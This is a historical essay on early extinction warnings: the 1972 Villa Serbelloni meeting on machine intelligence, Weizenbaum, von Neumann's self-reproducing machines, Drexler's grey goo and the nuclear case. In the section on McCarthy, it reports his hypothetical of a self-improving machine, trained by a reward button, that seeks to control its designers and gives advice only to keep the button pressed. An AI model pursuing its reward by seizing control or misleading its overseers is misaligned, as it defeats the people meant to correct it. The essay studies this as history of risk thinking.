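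The question was also about takeover, which everyone may survive. Butler expected people to live under the machines much as dogs live under people, so a respondent who agreed with him could have called the risk overwhelming without expecting anyone to die. This reading is more likely because most respondents thought that machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life, not cause it to atrophy. If much the same people answered both questions, a few of them probably expected a richer culture and also saw a substantial risk of takeover, which would be hard to reconcile if takeover meant extinction. Surveys with questions explicitly about extinction came only decades later.

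### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Michie had a personal connection to the early warnings through Good, his best friend when they broke German codes together during the war. Michie later became a geneticist, then turned to computers. In August 1970 he began writing to the Rockefeller Foundation about a conference on "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence worker". By April 1971 he was describing its subject as "the possible threats to man which might arise", and his examples were unemployment, damage to people's intellectual self-image, and military dangers.

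The foundation hosted the meeting from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, its conference centre on Lake Como. Ten men took part:

- From universities came Michie, John McCarthy and Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, and John Alan Robinson of Syracuse.
- From industry came Robert Taylor and Daniel Bobrow of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, and Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric.
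- Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, came as a layman with a personal interest in the subject.

William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers" as well as what he called computerologists. Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended. Her husband insisted that she was a full member, but Olson counted her among the wives, and she was not on the panel.

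Michie's reading list was just as narrow. It included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, which mentions that the human race might become redundant, but not Wiener's article. Two of the other papers he chose were technical and did not discuss social effects. As Powell points out, people outside the field had already written plenty on the subject.

Michie's own argument relied on a 1971 essay by Richard Gregory, "Social Implications of Intelligent Machines". Gregory, an experimental psychologist who had helped to found Michie's department at Edinburgh, had since moved to Bristol and did not attend. He thought it impossible to foresee the effects of intelligent machines without knowing what kind of intelligence they would have, and psychologists had no agreed definition of intelligence. He also drew a lesson from the history of engineering. Horse-drawn buses had led builders to put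 up poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the people who lived there fell ill. Nobody deciding whether to allow buses would have thought to ask about drains. Finally, Gregory imagined a machine acting as a judge and argued that nobody could settle whether this was morally acceptable by measuring the results.

The essay helped win the foundation's support, but Michie then tried to put numbers on the question, against Gregory's advice. He gave everyone two copies of his survey, one for the first day and one for the last.

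Green wrote an outline of the risks they discussed. People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, and lose control because they no longer understood complex systems. Machines might help "political megalomaniacs", or help elected governments watch and coerce their citizens. Countries might compete ruthlessly to develop machine intelligence. The group could not agree whether it would be good or bad if people merged with intelligent computers to form "mixed societies". The risks that Powell quotes from the outline do not include extinction.

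Michie explains in his article how people might lose control. Cities would link their computers for telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks and hospitals into a single system, which would happen even with ordinary computing. Engineers would later add the ability to plan and make decisions, borrowed from robots built to explore space or the ocean. City dwellers would then depend on a system that nobody could fully understand or control. Green adds in his outline that such a network might disregard human values, which is close to Wiener's worry. The network could kill many people if it cut off their water and power, though Michie does not go that far. But well over half of the world's population lived outside cities in 1972, so even a failure in every city would have left most people alive.

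The proposed remedies were mostly technical. Michie lists audits of computer programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs that would teach people to use intelligent systems. Bobrow wanted governments to control access to large collections of data. Nobody seems to have proposed limits on the research itself. At the end the group signed a statement that computing and automation had "increasingly important social consequences", but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. The statement did not call for any action.

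### McCarthy's case for waiting

McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, had doubts about the meeting from the start. On 21 April 1972 he wrote to Michie to set out the position he would take, and ended by suggesting that they might just waste each other's time. Powell found that McCarthy did attend, although Margaret Boden wrote in a 2016 book on the field that he refused to go.

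In the letter, McCarthy agreed with Good on nearly everything about how capable machines might become. He thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, and that this might take five years or five hundred. He also expected any machine as intelligent as a person to become far more intelligent with the next generation of computers.

McCarthy disagreed about what the machines would want. He thought that a machine would not develop a desire for freedom or power unless somebody deliberately tried to imitate the complexity of human motives, and he saw no good reason to do that. He thought it would be easier and better to have computers tell people how to achieve their goals within set limits. His argument resembles Samuel's, and he was just as confident that safeguards would work.

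But a few lines later he describes a case that neither he nor Samuel could easily explain away. Suppose designers build a machine that improves itself in ways they do not understand, and train it by pressing a reward button when it does well. The machine aims to get them to press the button. It can do this by pleasing them, but it may find it easier to control them. It would then seek power as a means to the aim they chose, even though nobody gave it a desire for power, so control would be a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense.

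This supplies part of what Good's warnings lacked, a reason for a machine to act against people. It stops short of extinction. Until the machine finds a way to press the button itself, it needs its designer alive to do so, much as Butler's machines needed people to repair them. McCarthy thought that existing attempts to build such systems were too primitive to be dangerous, and he favoured another approach, in which people would first understand intelligence and then program it. Powell notes that researchers later largely abandoned that approach in favour of neural networks. Training changes these networks in ways that their makers only partly understand, so they are more like the kind of system McCarthy warned about.

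McCarthy concluded that policy could wait. He reasoned that by the time people knew enough to build a machine as intelligent as themselves, they would also know much more about the consequences, and that one of their first questions to the machine should be how best to use it. He later compared planning any earlier to writing a recipe for rabbit stew without knowing how to catch a rabbit.

In 1972 this was a sensible attitude towards detailed rules, since nobody knew what the machines would be like, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter. If the machine might arrive within five years and then quickly become far more intelligent than people, they might have very little time between understanding it and having to control it. Asking the machine for advice is also only safe if people already have good reason to trust its answers, and McCarthy's reward-button machine would presumably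 recommend whatever kept the button pressed.

### The Lighthill report

While Michie was preparing to discuss how powerful machines might become, his field was being criticized for achieving too little. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of Britain's academic research, had asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence. He submitted his report in 1972, and the council published it in 1973. Lighthill wanted money to go to industrial and biomedical applications rather than robot building, and he was especially critical of Michie's work. Michie's funding suffered badly as a result.

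The robots of the time were no threat. Michie reports that the Edinburgh programs could pack simple objects onto a small surface and stack rings on pegs. A robot at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump from two main pieces, a gasket and six screws, working by touch alone. Michie thought it would be much harder for a machine to go to the tobacconist and back than to the Moon and back. Simple equations provide all the information a computer needs for the trip to the Moon, but on the way to the shop a machine may meet unexpected obstacles, such as a locked front door.

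According to Powell, Michie knew by the time he set the final agenda for the Italian meeting that the report would cost him money. She thinks this may be why the meeting changed. In April 1971 he had proposed to discuss only threats, but Green's 1972 outline lists about as many benefits as threats, including help for artists and composers and an "overwhelming" contribution to science. The title also changed, from the "responsibility" of researchers to the "implications" of their research. The timing fits Powell's explanation, and a scientist has little to gain from warning that his machines may be too powerful when his funders doubt they will ever be useful. But the evidence is circumstantial, and the foundation may have preferred a more balanced programme anyway.

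Powell also argues that the participants were "disingenuous" to say that 1972 was too early to speculate, since they speculated freely and had funding to protect. That seems unfair to McCarthy. The British council did not fund his laboratory, and his reasons for waiting, though not very good, had nothing to do with money. Powell herself attributes his attitude mainly to optimism about the technology.

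### Weizenbaum and the computers already in use

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised his colleagues for a different reason. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning what people typed into questions. People readily believed that the program understood them, although it had no understanding. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) explains that Weizenbaum had wanted to use ELIZA to study how people interpret things and interact with machines, but the script was so convincing for such a simple program that hardly anyone took an interest in anything else about ELIZA.

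In a 1972 article, which Michie put on the reading list for Villa Serbelloni, Weizenbaum complained that the typical essay about computers relied on computer scientists to protect everyone from harm. He wanted people to look at the side effects of computing, including its effect on "man's image of himself". In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not hand over some decisions to computers, such as those made by judges and therapists, even if computers can make them. He also attacked the American military's use of computers in the Vietnam War and called the leaders of his field the "artificial intelligentsia".

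Good's warning applied only to a machine more intelligent than any person, which many specialists thought was at least fifty years away. Weizenbaum's applied to ordinary computers that governments and companies had already installed. He thought the danger began when people trusted a machine with decisions it was unfit to make, and ELIZA had shown that people would trust a machine with very little intelligence. Readers who agreed with him had an urgent problem to deal with and did not need to consider how an ultraintelligent machine might behave. He warned of harm to human judgement and dignity, and to the people bombed in Vietnam, but not of human extinction.

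Michie believed that science and technology were on balance forces for good, so he accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy" in a review of the book. Powell thinks the two men had more in common than this suggests, since both feared programs that nobody could understand. Michie did more than anyone else from the Italian meeting to keep the subject going. He asked for £4,000 to continue the work for two years with the same group, although Balfour had warned him that the others showed "rather little support" for the idea. He then tried to arrange a second conference, on the Greek island of Spetsai, in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time failed to find enough money or participants. By then he was discussing the subject mainly with Balfour, the only one of the ten who did not work with computers.

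## Where did the idea of extinction by self-copying nanobots come from, and does it hold up?

The American engineer Eric Drexler first made the explicit claim that self-copying nanobots could destroy all life in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, more than ten years after Lederberg and Good wrote their warnings. He combined two older ideas, neither of which was meant as a warning. In the late 1940s John von Neumann worked out how a machine could make a working copy of itself, and in a 1959 talk a physicist raised the possibility of building things atom by atom.

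### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design early computers, wanted machines complex enough to solve difficult scientific problems. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, he saw self-reproduction and evolution as a way to get them. He explained his design for a self-reproducing machine in lectures in 1948 and 1949.

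He imagined a machine floating in a large container with a practically unlimited supply of parts. It would need only about a dozen kinds of part. Some would carry and combine signals, and others would be girders, muscles, and organs that weld or cut parts. The machine would catch parts that bumped into it, test them to see what they were, and join them up.

The obvious way to copy a machine is to inspect it and build another like it. Von Neumann thought this would be hard, because the parts of a machine connect in all directions and the inspector would easily lose track of which ones it had already listed. His machine works from a coded description instead, which he pictured as a long chain of girders with a side piece at some joints and none at others, like the holes in a punched tape. The design has four components:

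- The constructor, A, follows the description of any machine and builds that machine.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, sets the other two to work in the right order.
- The description, which he wrote as φ(X), encodes how to build a machine X.

The controller starts the copier, which uses up the description and makes two new ones. The constructor then builds X, using up one of these. Finally, the controller ties the other description to X and cuts the pair loose. Now let X be the combination A + B + C. The machine builds another A + B + C and gives it a description of itself, so it has reproduced. (The parent has lost its own description by then, so a parent that is to reproduce again needs a copier that makes three.)

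Von Neumann's machine uses the chain that describes it in two ways. The constructor follows the chain as instructions, and the copier simply duplicates it. Without this dual use, a complete description of the machine would have to include a description of itself, and so on forever. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call the dual use the key to avoiding this paradox. Biologists later found that cells do something similar, copying their DNA when they divide and reading it when they make proteins.

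The design also allows for evolution. Suppose the machine carries an extra device, D, that does some other job. A random change to the description of D gives the offspring a different device, which it passes on to its own offspring. A random change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile.

### The threshold of complexity

Living things have offspring as complicated as they are, and over many generations some have become much more complicated. Machines in factories, however, seem to make only things simpler than themselves, as a lathe does when it turns out parts. Von Neumann explained the difference by proposing a minimum level of complexity. Machines below this level can build only simpler ones, but a machine above it can build others as complex as itself or more so, and the process can become "explosive".

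*AI Risk & Opportunity* lists this passage as a forerunner of Good's intelligence explosion. It differs from the later fear of nanobots because von Neumann was talking about machines becoming more capable, whereas in Drexler's scenario they only have to become more numerous. Von Neumann also offered the threshold as a conjecture, guessing that it lay in the millions of parts and admitting that nobody yet knew how to define or measure complexity.

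Von Neumann's machine could not have escaped and eaten anything, because it needed ready-made parts. He knew that he had left out half the problem, possibly the more important half, by not asking how to make the parts from molecules. He also put off the question of fuel, and as *From Idea to Reality* points out, his machine could not repair damage. The only version he worked out in detail exists on a grid of squares, each of which can be in one of 29 states. One machine and its description would have taken up about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran a version of it on a computer until 1995.

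### Machines that live off the land

Few people outside von Neumann's audiences knew of his reasoning until *Scientific American* published an article about it in 1955. The same magazine then published *Artificial Living Plants* (1956), in which the American mathematician Edward Moore proposed a machine that could copy itself without a stockroom of parts. Freitas and Merkle call his proposal the first known suggestion for a practical use of self-copying machines.

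Moore's machine would stand on the seashore and take everything it needed from its surroundings, including nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium and chlorine from seawater, and silicon from the beach. It would run on sunlight, refine these materials, make them into wires, gears and pipes, and assemble a copy of itself. Its owners could then harvest the copies for magnesium, as farmers harvest cotton.

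Moore made two points that matter for the later debate. First, small machines can reproduce faster than large ones, because a machine that is twice as long, wide and high needs eight times as much material and energy but catches only four times as much sunlight. Algae can double in less than a week, while a sequoia may take centuries. Second, if the number of machines doubled every year, one machine would have more than a billion descendants after 30 years. He wrote that people could not let them reproduce indefinitely, because they would "soon fill up the oceans and the continents".

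Moore gave no size for his machines. If each took up ten square metres, they would cover the Earth's surface in 46 years, leaving no room for farms, and everybody would eventually starve. The article therefore contains part of a way for the machines to cause extinction, but Moore did not mention any deaths. He treated the crowding as a problem for managers to solve with regular harvests and international agreements about who could grow machines where. He also thought it safer, at least at first, for the machines to copy themselves exactly, so that they could not develop undesirable characteristics.

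Two fiction writers were gloomier. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories keep supplying the survivors of a nuclear war with goods they no longer want, using up the raw materials people need to rebuild. The survivors trick the factories into fighting each other. At the end, they discover that a ruined factory is shooting out metal seeds, each full of microscopic machinery that starts to build a miniature factory. Dick had thought of tiny self-copying machines that take what people need to live, but his characters are still alive at the end of the story, and they fear losing their resources.

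Stanisław Lem came closer in his novel *The Invincible* (1964). A spaceship crew lands on a planet with fish in its ocean but no life on land. The crew's biologist suggests that robots abandoned there long ago evolved by competing with each other, and that the winners were swarms of simple metal flies that run on sunlight. The swarms kill by producing strong magnetic fields that erase their victims' memories, leaving them unable to look after themselves. They have multiplied without control and emptied whole continents, but they have left the ocean alone and do not eat what they kill.

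### Feynman's talk of 1959

In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the American physicist Richard Feynman (1960) supplied the idea of building with atoms. He gave the talk to the American Physical Society in California on 29 December 1959, and spent much of it on how small things could be made. He calculated that an encyclopaedia would fit on the head of a pin, and that all the world's books, written in code, would fit in a speck of dust.

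Feynman suggested making very small machines with mechanical hands like those workers use to handle radioactive material. An operator moves a set of levers, and the hands copy the movements. The operator would first use them to build hands a quarter of the size, then use the smaller hands to build others a quarter of that size, and so on. After six rounds, the hands would be about 4,000 times smaller. If each set made ten new sets, there would be a million sets by then. Feynman wanted to go on to "a billion tiny factories", which would use less than 2% of the material in one full-sized lathe. In the distant future, he thought, people might arrange atoms one by one in any chemically stable pattern.

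This system grows quickly, but it cannot grow out of control. The hands do only what the operator does, and they get their power through wires. Each generation is also smaller than the last, so the series has to stop when it reaches the size of atoms. Von Neumann's machine, by contrast, makes a full-size copy of itself that can make further copies.

Feynman did not warn about any of this. He discussed practical difficulties, such as very small parts sticking together, and offered two $1,000 prizes, one for shrinking a page of print and one for a tiny electric motor. He also described a friend's idea for a mechanical surgeon small enough to swallow, which was the closest he came to discussing a machine that acts on the human body.

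### Who read the talk

In *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, Toumey (2008) counted how often scientific papers cited Feynman's talk, to test the claim, common in popular histories, that it founded nanotechnology. He found three citations in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. One of these early papers, from 1969, dismissed speculations of this kind as "completely vacuous so far as the real world is concerned". The talk did not receive ten citations in a single year until 1992.

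Toumey also wrote to scientists who developed the microscopes that can show and move single atoms. All four who replied said the talk had not influenced their work. Heinrich Rohrer, who shared a Nobel Prize for the first of these microscopes, said neither he nor his co-inventor had heard of the talk until a couple of years after their first publication.

Toumey's citation count doesn't measure how many people read the talk. Two popular magazines had printed versions of it in 1960, and the index he used has gaps. It omits a 1979 article in *Physics Today* that praised the talk, and Drexler first learned of the talk from that article. He was looking for references for his own scientific paper about building with molecules, published in 1981, so he had presumably already reached the main idea. He and Feynman met at a party that year and discussed the talk. It therefore reached the author of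 the nanobot scenario, but about twenty years after Feynman gave it.

### Grey goo

Drexler combined features that had so far appeared separately:

| Work | Copies itself unaided | Lives on natural materials | Microscopic | Harm to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's lectures, 1948–49 | Yes | No | No | None mentioned |
| Dick, "Autofac", 1955 | Yes | Yes | Only in its seeds | Uses up what survivors need |
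| Moore, 1956 | Yes | Yes | No | Would fill the planet if left alone |
| Feynman, 1959 | No | No | Yes | None mentioned |
| Lem, *The Invincible*, 1964 | Yes | Yes | No, about the size of flies | Has killed everything on land but not in the sea |
| Drexler, *Engines of Creation*, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Could destroy all life |

Drexler based his proposal, now usually called molecular nanotechnology, on assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build objects by putting atoms in place. At the speed Drexler gave, a million atoms a second, one assembler would take about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of carbon. A manufacturer would need trillions of them, and the easiest way to get them would be to have assemblers build copies of themselves.

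Drexler imagined a replicator (a self-copying assembler) made of about a billion atoms, which could therefore copy itself in 1,000 seconds, a little under 17 minutes. After 1,000 seconds there are two, after 2,000 seconds four, and after t seconds 2^(t/1,000). Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings, and 2^36 is about 69 billion. If the atoms are carbon, each machine weighs about two hundred-trillionths of a gram, and the total grows like this:

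| Time | Doublings | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 1.4 milligrams, about the same as a coarse grain of sand |
| 18 hours | 66 | 1.5 tonnes |
| 29 hours | 105 | 800 billion tonnes, more than all the carbon in living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | More than the Earth |

Drexler used this example in a chapter on manufacturing, to show how cheap goods could become. His replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals, and he notes that the bottle would run dry long before its copies outweighed the Earth.

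In a later chapter, Drexler warned about replicators that could copy themselves outside a bottle. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time might crowd out real ones and fill the world with inedible foliage. Tough artificial bacteria that ate anything could spread like pollen on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler reported that people who followed the subject called this the "gray goo problem", and concluded that humanity must not let certain kinds of accident happen.

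This is a more complete way to kill everyone than anything Lederberg or Good offered. A microbe needs a suitable host, and some people escape infection or recover from it. Nobody would be immune to a machine that uses flesh as raw material, and anyone it missed would have nothing to eat. The wind would carry it to Siberia and the Pacific islands. But it is unclear whether anyone could build such a machine, and whether it could grow as the table suggests.

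### What limits the growth

The doubling table proves very little, because the same arithmetic applies to ordinary bacteria. A gut bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would have descendants outweighing the Earth in less than two days. This hasn't happened in over three billion years because bacteria run out of food, poison their surroundings and get eaten. Drexler replied that engineers could use better materials and designs than evolution had found, so their machines might outcompete living things. That may be true, but the machines would still face physical limits.

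In 2000 Robert Freitas, an American nanotechnology researcher, tried to calculate these limits in a paper on global ecophagy, his term for the eating of the whole living environment. He considered raw materials, energy, how fast the machines could spread, and waste heat.

**Raw materials.** Living things consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. A machine made only of these elements could get all its materials from a forest, but one that also needed a rare metal would stop multiplying when the metal ran out. A machine made mostly of carbon could not turn the whole planet into copies of itself, because rock such as granite contains almost no carbon.

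Freitas assumed that taking apart living matter and rebuilding it as machines would use about 100 megajoules of energy per kilogram. Burning a kilogram of dry plant matter yields only about 18 megajoules, so machines that got all their energy this way would have to burn between five and six kilograms for every kilogram they rebuilt. They could also use sunlight, but it arrives slowly, and machines that multiplied in one place would soon shade each other. Moore wrote in 1956 that artificial plants would likewise cut off the light and choke themselves if they did not move apart.

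A population of self-copying machines keeps doubling only as long as all its members can find fresh material. Once a patch of machines has used up the material within reach, only those at the edge can keep copying themselves, and their spread then depends on how fast they travel. Dust on a steady wind of ten metres a second takes 23 days to get halfway round the world, so machines carried this way could not reach everywhere in 29 hours.

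The energy that self-copying nanobots use would end up as heat. All living things together have a dry weight of roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes. If converting this matter into nanobots took 100 megajoules per kilogram, it would release about as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in ten days. Nanobots that finished in one day would give off ten times as much heat as the Earth absorbs in that time, which everybody would notice. Even burning all the matter in a day would release about twice as much heat as the Earth absorbs. Freitas calculated that nanobots would need about 20 months to finish if they were to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which he considered near the threshold for immediate detection.

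These limits make a surprise attack over a weekend impossible, but if nothing stopped the machines, people would still be extinct after 20 months. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would reveal every version he examined early enough for people to respond. This assumes they would have some way of destroying the machines, and he recommended preparing one in advance.

### Smalley and Drexler

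Freitas assumed that someone could build the machines. Richard Smalley, an American chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, denied that anyone could. He had once admired Drexler's work. According to Toumey, Smalley credited *Engines of Creation* with getting him interested in nanotechnology, and he is said to have given copies of Drexler's books to senior people at his university.

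Smalley set out two objections to assemblers in *Scientific American* in September 2001. The first was that an assembler would have "fat fingers". In a chemical reaction, between five and fifteen atoms near the site move together, and an assembler would need a finger to control each one. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so there would not be room for them all. The second was that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom might bond to a finger and not come off. Feynman had mentioned a related problem with small parts in 1959, but he expected designers to get round it.

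Drexler answered in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom. An assembler would bring two reactive molecules together in the right position, and they would then react through ordinary chemistry. As proof that this was possible, he cited the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins by joining smaller molecules in the order its instructions specify. Smalley replied that ribosomes and similar molecules work in water, and that nobody could make steel or silicon chips that way. Drexler said he meant a dry factory in which machines would hold and move the molecules. Smalley did not believe that reactions would work reliably under those conditions, and he ended by accusing Drexler of frightening children.

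Ribosomes show that a molecular machine can follow instructions to build complicated molecules, so Smalley was wrong if he meant that no assembler of any kind is possible. But ribosomes are poor evidence for Drexler's dry machines, which would need a chemistry that hardly anyone had tested. In the best-known experiment with single atoms, two IBM scientists arranged 35 xenon atoms on a very cold metal surface. This showed that people can put atoms where they want them, but the atoms sat on the surface and did not join into a solid object.

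If Smalley was right, the only self-copying machines anyone could build at this scale would need water and would be much like bacteria. An engineered bacterium can still be dangerous, but it could not eat everything in its path, and the arguments about microbes would apply to it.

### The Royal Society report and nanofactories

In 2003, when newspapers were full of stories about grey goo, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. Their report, published in July 2004, covered self-copying nanobots in a short annex. The working group had found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible, and little sign that mainstream researchers wanted to build them. It was more concerned about loose nanoparticles, specks of material so small that they might get into the lungs or cells, and recommended that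 factories avoid releasing them until more was known. The group was judging the science as it stood in 2004, and did not prove that nobody could ever build a replicator.

In the same year, Drexler himself argued that manufacturers did not need small machines that copied themselves, though in 1986 he had expected them to use huge numbers of these. "Safe exponential manufacturing", a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in the United States, proposed a nanofactory instead. This desktop device would contain many tiny machines fixed in place, each doing one small job on a production line. It could make the parts for a second factory, so output could still grow exponentially. But the machines inside it could not move about, live on natural materials or mutate, and they would not work outside the factory.

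This rules out the accident Drexler had warned about. A machine that eats wild plants needs equipment for finding food, digesting it and moving around, and a manufacturer would have no reason to include any of it. Moore's harvesting scheme is an exception, since his machines were meant to get what they needed from their surroundings. But he imagined them as large, so their owners could have seen where they were.

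Somebody might still build grey goo deliberately. Phoenix and Drexler thought this would be very difficult and that few people would have reason to try, but they did not call it impossible, and they wanted governments to ban anything resembling such a machine. Lederberg's reason for generals to avoid contagious germs also applies here, because the goo would eat its makers too. Phoenix and Drexler were more worried that countries with nanofactories would mass-produce other new weapons, which would be easier to build and much more useful in a war.

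## Why did nuclear war gain acceptance as a route to extinction when the three others did not?

Eleven eminent people signed a manifesto about hydrogen bombs in 1955, and a large scientific conference agreed in 1983 that the bombs might end the human species. Grey goo received only a short annex in the Royal Society's 2004 report. There are at least seven plausible explanations for the difference, each involving an obstacle that might have stopped scientists from accepting a claim about extinction. If an explanation is right, its obstacle should be missing from the nuclear case and present in the other three.

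| Was this obstacle present? | Nuclear war | Microbes | Machines | Nanobots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No working technology | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No public event that showed the danger | Not after 1954 | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| No physical law for estimating the harm | Partly | Mostly | Yes | No |
| No organised advocates | No | No | Yes | No |
| Association with fiction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
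| Nearer harms took the attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General distrust of sudden global catastrophes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakening by 1986 |

Only the row about public events comes close to the right pattern, and it has problems too.

### Technology, events and calculations

Missing technology is a good explanation for why thinking machines and nanobots did not gain acceptance. The best robots of 1972 could stack rings on pegs, and nobody has ever built a nanobot that can copy itself using materials from its surroundings. The explanation does not work for microbes, because biological weapons already existed. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what could kill everyone, notes that leading states had major biological weapons programmes, and in 1969 the United States had stocks to destroy.

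No existing germ weapon could have killed everybody, since most of the agents that armies preferred hardly spread from person to person. But that doesn't explain why germ warfare failed to gain acceptance as a route to extinction, because nobody had built a cobalt bomb either, and Szilard's colleagues still checked his figures for one. Even the hydrogen bomb was untested when he described his cobalt version on the radio.

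A public event is a better candidate explanation, because the Castle Bravo test came just before the claim that nuclear war could cause extinction won wide agreement. But the influenza of 1918 was a much larger event than Bravo, and it did not win the same agreement for extinction by microbes. It spread over most of the inhabited world and killed between 1% and 5% of the population, by the estimates ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, so at least 95% of people survived. Bravo's fallout killed one man and left traces on several continents, and nobody could tell from those traces how many people a whole war would kill. A claim about extinction probably gains more support from an event that leaves the possible death toll unknown than from one that shows it. An event is not always necessary, however. In 1983 scientists agreed from calculations alone that nuclear war could cause extinction in a new way.

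Lederberg suggested the third explanation when he said that nuclear weapons have laws of scaling and germs do not. Physicists could scale up a blast, but the manifesto's signatories admitted that no one knew how far the radioactive particles would spread, so they were not relying on a calculation of the death toll. The explanation also fails for nanobots, because laws that let scientists estimate a harm also let them refute claims about it. Freitas could work out the nanobots' growth, energy supply and waste heat from ordinary physics, and his results counted against the most frightening version of the scenario.

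### Advocates, fiction and nearer harms

The nuclear scientists organised early. Veterans of the bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and it later printed Szilard's numbers. But the Pugwash conferences began two years after the manifesto, which prompted them, so they cannot have caused the agreement it expressed.

A lack of organized advocates fits as an explanation only for thinking machines, where Good's proposed association came to nothing and Michie could not assemble a second conference. Lederberg, Meselson, Kaplan and others campaigned ably for a ban on biological weapons, and they got a treaty. They mostly argued from the danger of epidemics rather than extinction, and that choice itself needs explaining. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology, but grey goo still won little support among chemists.

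Association with fiction probably does not explain why the warnings about robots in particular failed to gain acceptance, because nuclear war featured in at least as much fiction. H. G. Wells did complain in 1897, in a line that Beard and Torres use as an epigraph, that if a story writer took up human extinction, every reviewer in London would call the theme "utterly impossible". Wells himself wrote about atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* in 1914, decades before anyone could build one. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) and Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr Strangelove* (1964) reached huge audiences, and physicists continued to worry about fallout.

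Fiction may have had a subtler effect on which version of a warning people remembered, though this does not explain why they accepted the nuclear one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the tendency to take engaging scenarios more seriously than dull ones "good-story bias". As Beard and Torres report, he warned that people may come to believe that "the boring scenario is too far-fetched to be worth taking seriously". Wiener's bottle factory is a boring scenario. A robot revolt like the one in *R.U.R.* makes a better play, but Samuel could dismiss it by pointing out that machines have no will. That objection did not answer Wiener's duller worry. The bias may also favour scenarios with survivors, since a story usually needs somebody left to follow.

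Nearer harms drew concern in all four cases. Weizenbaum worried about Vietnam and the misuse of ordinary computers, the press coverage of the WHO report was about tear gas and defoliants, and the Royal Society was more concerned about loose nanoparticles. In the 1950s, a nuclear war could destroy London or Moscow in an afternoon, but people still talked about extinction.

Nuclear war may have gained acceptance partly because its nearer harms resembled the extinction people feared. The sick fishermen on the *Lucky Dragon* had received a small dose of the fallout that was supposed to kill everyone, so worrying about them led naturally to the larger fear. Worrying about unemployment caused by computers does not lead to a fear of extinction in that way. This explanation fits microbes less well, because an ordinary epidemic also resembles an extinction-level one, yet governments that worried about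 ordinary epidemics did not go on to claim that one could cause extinction.

### The distrust of sudden catastrophes

For more than a century, most geologists explained the Earth's features by slow processes such as erosion and uplift, a doctrine called uniformitarianism. William Whewell coined the word in 1832 in an anonymous review of Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology* (Romano 2015, *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences*). Lyell held that natural processes had always worked at much the same rate and intensity. According to National Geographic's *A Catastrophic Career*, uniformitarianism was one of two dogmas that still dominated geology when Walter Alvarez began his doctorate at Princeton in 1962. A scientist trained to distrust claims of sudden global catastrophe might well have dismissed an engineered plague or a swarm of nanobots without looking closely.

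Alvarez helped to end the doctrine's dominance. He was studying a layer of clay laid down at the end of the Cretaceous period, when the dinosaurs disappeared, and wanted to know how long it had taken to form. His father Luis, a physicist, and two chemists, Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, helped him measure its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. They assumed that iridium from meteorites falls at a steady rate, so they could use the amount in the clay to estimate how long the layer had taken to form. They found far more iridium than a steady rate could explain. In 1980 they proposed in *Science* that an enormous asteroid had struck the Earth and disrupted the climate. No crater was known, but according to *Crater, Catastrophe, Contingency*, researchers eventually found the same iridium-rich clay at more than 100 sites around the world.

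Opinion then changed over about a decade. *Catastrophes and Earth History* (1984), a book from a symposium at Woods Hole, argued that explanations of Earth's history should no longer rely only on processes familiar from human experience. In the early 1990s geologists recognised a buried structure at Chicxulub, Mexico, as the impact crater.

These dates rule out distrust of catastrophes as the main explanation. The manifesto's signatories readily accepted the idea of a sudden global catastrophe 25 years before the Alvarez paper, when uniformitarianism was still orthodox. None of them was a geologist, and a doctrine about rivers and mountains had little bearing on what engineers might do on purpose. And although scientists were getting used to the idea of sudden mass extinctions by 1986, most of them did not become more willing to believe in grey goo.

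### How much was left to prove

None of the seven explanations cleanly separates nuclear war from the other three routes, but the four claims differed in how much of each people had already observed. By 1955 hydrogen bombs existed, instruments had tracked their fallout across oceans, and people knew that radiation kills. They still didn't know whether a war would spread enough radioactivity to kill people everywhere.

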